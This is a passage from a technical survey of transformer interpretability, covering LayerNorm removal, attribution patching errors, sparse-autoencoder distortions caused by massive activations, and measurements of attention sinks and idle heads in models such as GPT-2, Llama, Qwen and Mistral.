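| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 0.00% |

The zero follows from the algebra, since the two quantities are identical when the divisor is constant. The 49% is more informative, but it may overstate the problem in practice because it concerns the raw logit of one token. Part of a change in scale can shift all the logits equally, which doesn't affect the probabilities. Researchers usually attribute the difference between two logits, where a shared shift cancels.

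Direct logit attribution can be wrong about a head's importance even when its error is zero. If a later head erases an early head's output, the early head's direct effect still includes the erased part, so an exact measurement of that effect still gives the early head false credit.

Confidence neurons, however, stop working without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three leading ones in each version of GPT-2 medium. Replacing their activations with their means raised the loss in the original but not in the version without LayerNorm, as expected if these neurons act only through LayerNorm's divisor. The version without LayerNorm is also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the neurons' lack of effect isn't the only reason.

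A model without LayerNorm is therefore easier to analyze, but it isn't quite the same model, and its housekeeping differs too. In GPT-2 medium with LayerNorm, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in a single layer. Without LayerNorm, its length stays between about 300 and 500 throughout, much like other tokens. The training penalty encourages this, but the same change occurred in runs without the penalty. Huge vectors probably become harmful without LayerNorm because a constant divisor doesn't shrink them before they reach the next block.

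The sinks mostly remain, as the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls only from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' finding that models trained from scratch can have sinks without massive activations. It also fits the mechanism in GPT-2, where the learned position encoding still marks the first token when that token's vector has ordinary length. The measure counts only attention, so it doesn't show whether the remaining sinks still have short value vectors.

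### Why attribution patching stays inaccurate

Attribution patching estimates the result of activation patching for all components at once. Instead of copying each activation $a$ from one run into another, it multiplies the change in the activation by a gradient:

$$\Delta \approx \nabla_a f(x_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\big(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}\big)$$

Researchers had suspected that normalization was a main source of error. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, at points in the residual stream where the method is known to do badly. The method did no better without LayerNorm (the average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082).

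The softmax is a plausible cause of error in attribution patching, and its effect should be largest in idle heads. For the earlier example of a sink with 98% of the attention, the gradient of the sink's share with respect to its logit is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.019. If some component lowers that logit from 5 to 0, the gradient predicts that the share will fall by about 10 percentage points, but it actually falls by 73, from 98% to 25%. Attribution patching would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a component that activates an idle head.

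*AtP* (2024) identifies this kind of saturation as one of two causes of missed components. It handles saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly when patching queries and keys, and using gradients only from there on. The other cause is that large positive and negative effects cancel, which it addresses by randomly dropping parts of the backward pass.

Jafari and colleagues replace the gradient in attribution patching with LRP coefficients. In GPT-2 Large, they compared both estimates with real activation patching for the outputs of the feed-forward blocks. Attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, compared with 0.956 for their method. This improvement does not necessarily contradict the LayerNorm result, because holding the normalization divisor constant is only one of their changes. They also hold the attention weights constant and simplify the activation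 functions, and any of these changes could be responsible. Switching the rules on one at a time would show which.

Because the method holds attention and normalization constant, it cannot measure effects that work by changing either of them. It should therefore miss confidence neurons, neurons that reduce heads' output by directing their attention to BOS, and the heads in the Mary-and-John circuit that only affect where other heads attend. The improvement is indeed largest for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream, and smaller for attention outputs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rules to find circuits, so its circuits will tend to leave out such components.

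Learning the scores may work better than choosing which parts to hold constant. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) rates methods by how well their top-ranked heads and feed-forward blocks reproduce the model's behavior. On addition problems, gradient times activation scores 0.14, AttnLRP 1.19 and a learned ranking 1.89.

Researchers can check what any attribution method missed by actually patching random groups of the components it ranked low, as *AtP* recommends. This gives a statistical limit on the size of any overlooked effect. Like all patching, the check misses components that do the same thing on both prompts.

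## Errors in sparse autoencoders caused by massive activations

Many heads and neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the credit that attribution methods give them is hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to avoid this problem by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. These features are different from outlier features, which are single channels. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations distort both scores researchers commonly use to judge an SAE.

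### How an SAE is trained and scored

For an activation $x$, a common type called a TopK SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-\mu-b)+c)\big), \qquad \hat x = \mu + b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, and $b$ and $c$ are learned biases. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every feature a score, TopK keeps the $k$ largest positive scores and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder sums the directions $d_j$ weighted by the resulting scores. Training minimizes the squared error $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$.

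Other types limit activity by penalizing the sum of the $z_j$. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) explains that the directions must then have a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

The first score is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the total squared error divided by the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. The second is a feature's importance, which is how much the language model's loss rises when it receives a reconstruction with that feature set to zero. GPT-2's SAEs look excellent on both scores. They explain 99.6% of the variance, and removing a single feature can raise perplexity by 17%.

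Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the residual stream after the middle block of ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two of Llama 3.1, two of Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the stream has channels, and 64 of them could be active on each token. They repeated the training with different random seeds to see which features recurred.

### Variance explained, with and without PC1

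The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of activations varies most. Massive activations can dominate it even if few tokens have them, because variance depends on squared distances from the mean. Suppose one of 4,096 channels has a value of 2,000 for 1% of tokens and about 0 for the rest, and every channel otherwise has a variance of 1. The large values contribute $0.01\times0.99\times2000^2 = 39{,}600$ to the total variance and everything else contributes about 4,096, so one direction accounts for 91% of the total. In the ten models, PC1 accounts for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

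Let $v_1$ be the PC1 direction and $w_1$ its share of the variance. The error $e = x-\hat x$ splits into a part along $v_1$ and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and

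$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 99.888%, so the reported score should understate the content error by a factor of $1/0.00112$, or about 890. This matches the measurements, in which the total FVU is 0.00037. The SAE therefore seems to explain 99.96% of the variance, but it leaves 33.0% of the content variance unexplained.

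| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained, as reported | Content variance unexplained | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891.5 times |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 31.7 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 30.6 times |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26.4 times |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% | 4.5 times |
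| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 times |

The reported score ranks Qwen's SAEs first, although they leave the most content unexplained.

Calling the rest "content" assumes that PC1 holds little information about the text, and two tests by Delisle and Tan support this assumption. Classifiers that sort texts by topic or sentiment score 86.2% on Qwen's activations with PC1 and 86.3% without it, but only 38.7% on PC1 alone.

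In the other test, they replaced each token's PC1 value with an average. Using the average over all tokens raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average over tokens at the same position left it at 2.60. GPT-2 behaves similarly. In these two models, PC1 is close to constant at each position, so it passes the constancy test for housekeeping when the average is taken separately for each position. In Qwen, even the position average raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, probably because its massive activations also fall on later tokens, whose positions vary between texts.

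### Why the most important features don't recur

Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if another training run produces a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, about 47% of all features are shared, but on average only 5.5% of the 50 most important features are.

The cause is that an SAE can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction. One feature pointing along $v$ would be enough. But take any direction $u$ perpendicular to $v$, any angle $\theta$ below 90°, and two features

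$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u.$$

If both fire with strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $av$. TopK limits only how many features fire, so when 64 can fire, this solution is as good as the simple one. Another run may learn a $u$ perpendicular to the first run's, in which case its two features have a cosine similarity of only $\cos^2\theta$ with the first run's. At $\theta = 60°$ that is 0.25, far below the threshold.

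The same example shows why removing only one of these features does damage. With $a = 1000$ and $\theta = 60°$, each feature fires with strength 1,000. Without $d_-$, the reconstruction is $500v + 866u$, which loses half of the PC1 signal and adds a large false signal along $u$. Removing both features would delete the PC1 signal but add nothing false.

Delisle and Tan tested which error matters by removing only the part of each top-50 feature that lies outside PC1, which left the PC1 reconstruction intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in GPT-2, Qwen and two Pythia models. Most of these features' apparent importance therefore comes from what Li and Janson call spoofing, which is harm caused by a misleading replacement rather than by lost information.

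Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles". Each model has between 38 and 106 of them, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of tiles recur in another run. In the seven models where PC1 explains at least 93% of the variance, tiles are concentrated at the top of the importance ranking, where researchers tracing circuits often start. The ranking is less affected further down, and GPT-2's top 300 features recur more often than average.

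The ranking also depends on the ablation method. In GPT-2, replacing a feature's activation with values drawn from all tokens, including the many zeros, gives a top-50 sharing rate of 4%. Replacing it only where the feature fires, with another of its nonzero values, gives 83%. A likely reason is that a tile fires at nearly the same strength each time, so the second method barely changes its activation, just as mean ablation barely changes a constant component. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the second method gives only 27.5%.

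### Penalizing large activations

In the example above, the two features' activations add up to $a/\cos\theta$, which is smallest when both point along $v$. A penalty on the sum of activations should therefore favor features aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan added this penalty to GPT-2's TopK SAEs. At the highest penalty strength in that series, sharing among the top 50 features rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the average number of active features and the content error changed by less than 1%.

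Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50, and their number rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the two-feature example suggests a single aligned feature. They also became much more reproducible, with 72% recurring in other runs, up from 3%. The penalty evidently makes training settle on similar directions across runs, but the example only partly explains how.

The strength of the penalty must also be chosen carefully. In another set of GPT-2 runs, which limited gradient size, the same strength left only 53 of 3,072 features active, and the autoencoder explained none of the content variance.

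### Training without PC1

The other repair, which Delisle and Tan call bypass, keeps PC1 away from the SAE:

1. Estimate $v_1$ from the training activations.
2. Subtract each activation's PC1 part and train the SAE on what remains.
3. When passing a reconstruction to the language model, add the original PC1 part back, so that its attention sinks keep working.

For existing SAEs, a version that takes less compute leaves the dictionary unchanged and drops features from the ranking if their squared cosine with PC1 is 0.01 or more. This excludes 0.7% to 3.9% of active features. The table gives the percentage of features that recur in another run.

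| Model | All features | Top 50 | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2 | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The Gemma models, in which PC1 is weakest, never had the ranking problem, so the repairs change little. Their reported variance explained is still misleading, but by a much smaller factor than Qwen's.

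Bypass also improves reconstruction, reducing content error by 33.9% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models. On tokens with massive activations, a standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 places for features aligned with PC1, leaving almost none for other features. Bypass has a slight advantage because it carries the PC1 value as a 65th number. When the total is held at 64, Qwen still keeps 99.4% of its gain and the three other models tested keep 68% to 80%. Inserting Qwen's reconstructions into the model raises its loss by 0.065 with bypass and by 0.115 without it.

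The corrected rankings are also more useful for changing a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five features chosen from the top 50. In Pythia-1.4B, this never worked with the standard ranking, but it worked in 31.9% of cases when aligned features were excluded and in 37.5% with bypass. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the success rates rose from zero to less than 10%. In Gemma-2-2B, the success rate stayed at about 64%.

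Neither repair makes the whole dictionary reproducible. With bypass, between 44% and 68% of all features recur, much as before, and the penalty raises GPT-2's figure only to 57%. In SAEs that rely entirely on the penalty, with no fixed limit on active features, 69% to 85% recur. With bypass, 11% to 28% of the content also remains unexplained. Bypass changes the average accuracy of classifying texts with 20 features by less than one percentage point in every model. With bypass, written descriptions of the top features predict their activity better in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

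### Scoring features by direction

Long vectors also affect which features fire. A standard encoder scores a feature by the inner product $\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert w_i\rVert\cos(x,w_i)$, where $x$ is the activation and $w_i$ is the feature's encoder weights, so a longer activation raises the score of every feature that has positive cosine similarity with it. This matters most for BatchTopK. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* limits the total number of active features across a batch instead of setting a limit for each token, which lets complicated tokens use more features but also lets long vectors leave fewer for short ones.

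Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, object that this counts something the model mostly ignores, because normalization removes a vector's length before the next block reads it. When they swapped the directions of random pairs of tokens in the residual stream, the model's output changed 219 times as much as when they swapped the lengths. Their encoder uses the score

$$s_i(x) = e^{b}\,\lVert x\rVert^{a}\cos(x,w_i) + c_i,$$

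with $a$ learned during training. At $a=1$ this is the usual inner product with encoder weights of length 1, and at $a=0$ only direction counts.

Suppose a token of length 100 has a cosine of 0.3 with one feature, and a token of length 20 has a cosine of 0.9 with another. The inner products are 30 and 18, so the worse match scores higher. If the length is raised to the power $a = 0.26$, the value learned in training on Qwen3-8B, before it is multiplied by the cosine, the scores become about 1.0 and 2.0, which puts the better match first.

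In that model, both kinds of SAE explain 77% of the variance, but the cosine version's features match recognizable concepts more often. When each of eight classification tasks uses only its single best feature, the cosine version raises average accuracy from 66.7% to 80.8%. Letting every feature learn its own exponent $a$ raises it to 81.3%, and none of the learned exponents exceeds 0.5.

The standard dictionary has 55,789 features with no counterpart in the cosine dictionary, and Naihin and Stambler describe these as responding mainly to vector length. The missing counterparts are weak evidence for this, because Delisle and Tan find that only about half of features recur even between identical training setups. Stronger evidence is that 86% of these features' activations fall on the quarter of tokens with the longest vectors. But probably only a few tokens in that quarter have massive activations,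 so the figure doesn't show how much of the problem massive activations cause.

Competition between tokens can't be the whole explanation either, because the cosine score also improves accuracy by 5 to 7 points in ordinary TopK SAEs. There, each token keeps its own 64 or so features, and its length multiplies all its feature scores equally. Naihin and Stambler point out that the inner product also favors features with long encoder weights, which their method prevents.

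The gain is smaller in Gemma-2-2B, at 3.4 points, and the standard SAE does better on sentiment. In deep layers of Pythia and Falcon models, which use LayerNorm, the cosine version loses its advantage. Normalizing the activations before training isn't equivalent. When Delisle and Tan did this with Qwen-2.5-7B, content error rose from 32% to 47%.

### Leaving out BOS and other extreme tokens

A simpler precaution is to drop the BOS token's activations from the training data. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, did so for Llama 3.1 8B after finding that these activations made training unstable. They were training transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to reproduce a feed-forward block's output from its input. The language model still read BOS and so had its usual sink, because they discarded the token's activations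 only afterwards. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) likewise excludes BOS, end-of-text and padding tokens, but *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains on raw activations from every position.

Whether the precaution works depends on where a model's massive activations are. Delisle and Tan measured the first principal component's share of the variance before and after dropping the first position and any special tokens.

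| Model | All tokens | Without first and special tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS in the input | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the method works only if the input contains BOS. Without it, massive activations presumably also appear at later tokens, much as those in Mistral-7B move to the first full stop. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 still dominates after the exclusion.

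Filtering by activation norm can catch such tokens wherever they occur. Qwen Scope, a released set of SAEs for Qwen models, excludes activations with extreme norms. On Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found that excluding about 0.8% of tokens in the early and middle layers reduced the understatement factor from a range of 92 to 220 to about 1.03.

An SAE trained without the extreme tokens can't reconstruct them accurately. For GPT-2, such an SAE reconstructs ordinary tokens about as well as a standard SAE, but inserting its reconstructions at every position gives the model a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. Researchers using such an SAE should leave the model's original activations in place at the extreme tokens. Even then, filtering these tokens out of training can increase the content error on ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering raised that error from 27.8% to 34.3%,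 while bypass lowered it to 23.6%.

Some layers need no correction. In Pythia-1.4B's last block, PC1 accounts for only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top features recur without correction, which is consistent with late blocks canceling massive activations. In the vision transformer DINOv2-base, adding registers cut PC1's share of the variation between patches from 96% to 4%.

### Features that are active on many tokens

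SAEs also learn "dense" features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that many of these features represent real structure in the model. They look like failures because SAEs are meant to learn rarely active features, and some researchers have added penalties to remove them.

Researchers removed the subspace spanned by an SAE's dense features from Gemma 2 2B's layer-25 activations, then trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned almost no dense features. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary features had no such effect, so the density comes from the model's activations themselves. Many dense features form pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because an SAE's feature activations can't be negative and it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive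 or negative.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several kinds of dense feature:

- **Position features** track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence. The paragraph features aren't fooled by extra line breaks.
- **Word-type features**, mostly in early layers, separate nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words.
- **Topic features** in the middle layers seem to mark which of a text's subjects is currently active, such as facts about a casino or the search for its buyer.
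- **Confidence features** affect how spread out the predictions are, largely through the final normalization, as confidence neurons do.
- **Letter features** in the last layer raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a given letter. They make up 20% of the dense features there.
- **One pair aligned with PC1** rebuilds most of that direction.

The topic features are the most surprising because their meaning seems to change from text to text. The researchers strengthened one feature in a pair and asked another language model which feature's examples the continuation resembled. For the pairs that responded best, its answer was undecided in at most 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The features could still have a fixed but very abstract meaning.

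Only the last kind in the list is clearly related to massive activations. Position features may be useful for many tasks, but they fail the constancy test because their values change from token to token. The letter features are part of the prediction itself. The classification covers fewer than half of the dense features, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer ones.

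Removing features because they fire often would therefore discard useful ones and miss most tiles. In GPT-2, only 1.4% of tokens have massive activations. About 63 features aligned with PC1 fire on each of these tokens, but only about three fire on an ordinary token, so most tiles must fire too rarely to count as dense. Checking each feature's alignment with PC1 identifies tiles directly.

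## How much of a network is housekeeping

Depending on what one counts, the housekeeping parts described so far make up less than 0.0001% of a transformer or 99.9% of it.

| Model | Measure | Denominator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' 15-billion-parameter model | Attention to the first token | All attention | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Attention to sinks, broadly defined | All attention | 59.8% |
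| Mistral-7B | Positions where the median head puts at least 90% of its attention on sinks | All positions tested | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Heads that give BOS over 80% of their attention on average | 16,128 heads | 78.3% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | Heads that give the first token over half of their attention | All heads | 31% |
| 14 language models, average | Heads that researchers can zero on a given input with little loss | All heads | 12.2% |
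| BERT-base | Scales and biases of the two outlier channels | About 110 million parameters | Under 0.0001% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Variance along PC1 | Variance after the middle block | 99.9% |
| Ten language models | SAE features partly aligned with PC1 | Active features | About 1% |

The figures in the table can't be added to give an overall percentage, partly because they overlap. In a Llama model, the massive activation at the first token contributes to the shares of parameters, variance and attention, so adding them would count one mechanism three times. The figures can't be compared either, because their units differ.

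### Attention to the first token

Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, define "sink mass" as the average share of attention that lands on the first token:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{LH(T-1)}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{t=2}^{T} a^{(\ell,h)}_{t1}$$

One measure of housekeeping is the share of attention that goes to the first token, averaged over all layers, heads and positions. The average leaves out the first position, which can attend only to itself. In Qiu and colleagues' model without gates, the average is 46.7%, but one layer reaches 83%.

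The baseline for attention to the first token depends on the length of the text. If attention were perfectly even, position $t$ would give the first token $1/t$ of its attention, which averages about 2.9% over 160 tokens and 0.35% over 2,048. Rizwan and colleagues use $1/T$ as the baseline, where $T$ is the length of the text, so they describe a sink mass of 50% at 160 tokens as 80 times the even share, when it is about 17 times.

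A sink ratio measures the share of heads whose attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, so it can differ between models with the same sink mass. Suppose every head in one model gives the first token half of its attention, while in another model half the heads give it all of their attention and the rest give it none. Both models have a sink mass of 50%. The first model's sink ratio is 100% at a threshold of 0.3 and 0% at a threshold of 0.8, while the second model's is 50% at both.

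Barbero and colleagues write that almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to BOS, but the 78.3% in their results is the share of heads that give BOS more than 0.8 of their attention on average. BOS could therefore receive anywhere from 63% ($0.783\times0.8$) to 96% of the attention. The share of heads above the threshold is higher in larger models, but this doesn't mean that fewer heads are working. About 550 of the 8B model's 1,024 heads fall below the threshold, compared with about 3,500 of the 405B model's 16,128.

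The same weights can also give different sink ratios. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with BOS at the start of each document and let tokens attend only within their own document. Its sink ratio was 83% when the test text began with BOS and 50% when it didn't, while the loss was almost the same (2.67 and 2.68).

Su and colleagues cite a looser count, in which the first token receives more attention than any other token in 98% of heads in LLaMA and similar models. The count is looser because a token in a long text can receive the most attention with only a small share of the total. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that sink ratios also rise with head size, which makes them hard to compare across architectures.

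None of these figures measures wasted capacity, since gates that remove the sink silence the heads about as much.

### A census of Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B distribute their attention over 100 passages of 2,048 tokens each, taken from four novels. Sinks received 59.8% of the attention overall. Their share was 84% in layer 2 but only 35% to 39% in layers 0 and 13.

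For this figure, Oskin defines sinks as the BOS token, the first 64 positions, all newlines and any token that receives more than 5% of the attention in its passage. A character's name could pass the 5% threshold because many heads need information from it, so the total may include some attention that isn't housekeeping.

An intervention supports the view that most sink attention does not read information from tokens. Oskin found that spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the 64 most recent tokens hurt the model more than zeroing the head. The sink evidently keeps unwanted content out of the residual stream, at least in layers 0 and 8, the layers tested.

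Sixty percent of attention goes to sinks, but most heads are still partly active at most positions. Oskin counts a head as abstaining at a position if at least 90% of its attention goes to sinks. By this measure, the median head abstains at 3.8% of positions, and three-quarters of heads abstain at no more than 22.6%.

Of the attention that doesn't go to sinks, 17.3% goes to commas, articles and other function tokens at least 65 tokens back. Oskin argues that these tokens behave like sinks too. Including them would raise the sinks' share of attention from 59.8% to about 67% ($0.598 + 0.402\times0.173$), but the evidence is thin. Oskin wrote rules that predict the next token by copying from wherever a group of heads attends, then measured how much each rule improved a simple predictor's agreement with the model. The rule for distant function tokens added at most 0.14 percentage points, compared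 with about 1.6 for 16 heads that read distant content. But the rules for the current and previous tokens added at most 0.08 points, and Oskin thinks attention to those tokens usefully gathers local information, so the test can't distinguish idle attention from attention that serves an intermediate step.

The census also suggests that whole heads are a poor unit for counting. Oskin sorted the non-sink attention into 12 operations, such as reading the previous token, and in the median head the main operation accounts for only 23% of that head's non-sink attention. This attention is spread unevenly across heads, with 323 heads carrying half of it and the 164 least active carrying 5%.

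### Heads that do nothing on a given input

*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* tests for inactivity by zeroing heads in 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families. It compares 12 scores, which are six measures used both directly and relative to the layer's average:

- attention to the first token
- how concentrated the attention is
- the length of the first token's value vector
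- the average length of all value vectors
- the length of the head's output at the last token
- the average length of the head's output

For each input, the researchers zeroed every head whose score passed a threshold. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original, averaged over the 14 models. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

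| Benchmark | Heads chosen by attention to the first token | Heads chosen by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |

On MMLU, a score based on the first-token sink misses more than 7% of a model's heads. The comparison somewhat favors the alternatives, because the last column uses the best of 11 scores for each model. Still, one score, average output length relative to the layer, ranked first for eight models and in the top three for 13.

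Output length identifies removable heads better than attention to the first token does, because zeroing a head removes exactly its output, and removing a short output changes little. Heavy attention to the first token is only one way to get a short output. Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens whose values have length 0.05. Its output is at most 0.05 long, although each token receives only half of the attention. OLMo-2 models often have two sinks like this, and Qwen2.5-7B tends to use the second token as a sink. In the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 7B, attention to the first token identifies only 1.5% of heads as removable, while output length identifies 19.5%.

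Attention scores also depend more on the prompts than relative output length does. Flagging 15% of heads in that OLMo-2 model required a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, while the thresholds for relative output length were 0.457 and 0.435.

The percentages for individual models are rough. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* reports that fine-tuning barely changes the distribution of scores. Yet the share of heads that can be removed rises from 8.3% in the base version of OLMo-2 7B to 19.5% in the instruction-tuned version, and falls from 17.1% to 11.0% in Llama-3.1-8B. Small differences in where accuracy crosses the 1% threshold probably cause much of this variation.

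A head that is inactive on one input isn't necessarily useless. The researchers chose heads afresh for every input, so the 12% is an average over changing sets, and a head that is inactive on prose may be active on code. The benchmarks also require only choosing between given answers. The study doesn't test text generation, where wrongly zeroing one head could spoil the rest of the text.

### Removing the same heads permanently

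*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* permanently removes attention heads, starting with those that attend most to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token. The table shows the effect of removing 12.5% of heads. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems that a model has to solve step by step.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 59.7% → 59.4% | 39.2% → 26.3% | 10.2 → 11.3 |
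| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% → 63.4% | 49.1% → 44.5% | 7.7 → 11.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.1% → 69.0% | 86.1% → 31.7% | 17.3 → 19.9 |

Removing these heads barely affects MMLU scores but severely hurts Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. One likely reason is that the researchers measured attention to BOS on MMLU questions, just as the model began its answer, so they selected heads that are idle in that setting. Errors also accumulate over a long solution. Choosing heads by sink score still works better than using two standard pruning criteria, which leave Qwen3-4B with 1.7% and 18.8% on GSM8K.

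The results for heads don't carry over to layers. A layer full of idle heads can still have an active feed-forward block. Removing 12.5% of Gemma-3-4B's heads lowers its average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests from 64.8% to 64.1%, while removing the four of its 34 layers with the most attention to BOS lowers it to 58.9%.

How strongly a head attends to the sink can also be a poor guide to its importance. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, removed heads one at a time from Qwen2.5-Omni, which processes video, audio and text. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.755 improved the combined result of two tests by 1.36 points, while removing one with a score of 0.776 worsened it by 3.91 points. They picked these two examples after testing many heads, so chance may explain some of the contrast.

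### Redundant or dormant

Pruning studies usually treat sink heads as redundant. Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, argues that they are dormant capacity that retraining can recover. ALiBi is a way of encoding position that lowers each attention logit in proportion to the distance between the tokens, at a rate that differs from head to head. In four models of the BLOOM family, which uses ALiBi, 31% to 44% of heads give the first token more than half of their attention. Schallon calls these heads collapsed and repairs them in the 1.7-billion-parameter model as follows:

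1. Replace their query, key and value weights with random ones.
2. Set their output weights to zero, so that they add nothing at first.
3. Freeze the rest of the model and train only these heads.

After two rounds, 379 of the model's 384 heads counted as healthy, up from 242. Training the collapsed heads without resetting their weights revived none of them. But "healthy" means only that a head gives the first token at most half its attention, which doesn't show that it does anything useful. The perplexities below are a better test.

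| Model | 12 varied prompts | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 32.4 |
| Repaired with web text | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| Repaired with a curated collection | 28.8 | 74.1 |

The repaired models improve only on the kind of text they were retrained on, as expected from ordinary fine-tuning. In another of Schallon's experiments, resetting 18 more heads, 14 of which were healthy, lowered perplexity on the training text further, from 15.1 to 12.7, before the model began to overfit. The gain therefore doesn't depend on the heads having been idle. Retraining the same number of heads, all of them working, would be a useful control.

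Schallon's attribution of the collapse to steep distance penalties also seems backwards, because by the paper's own formula the collapsed heads mostly have the shallowest penalties. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 in the steepest head and 0.39 in the shallowest. A head with a steep penalty can hardly attend to the first token from far away, so it may be that only the heads with shallow penalties can use it as a sink.

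Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, provide better evidence for unused capacity. They define a head's activity as one minus its average attention to the sink, or as its average gate value in models with explicit gates. Without intervention, a few heads in each layer dominate, and in a 2-billion-parameter model they are largely the same ones on every dataset. The researchers then trained models with a penalty on unequal activity:

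$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\sum_{\ell} H\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of head activity in layer } \ell}{\text{mean head activity in layer } \ell}\right)^2$$

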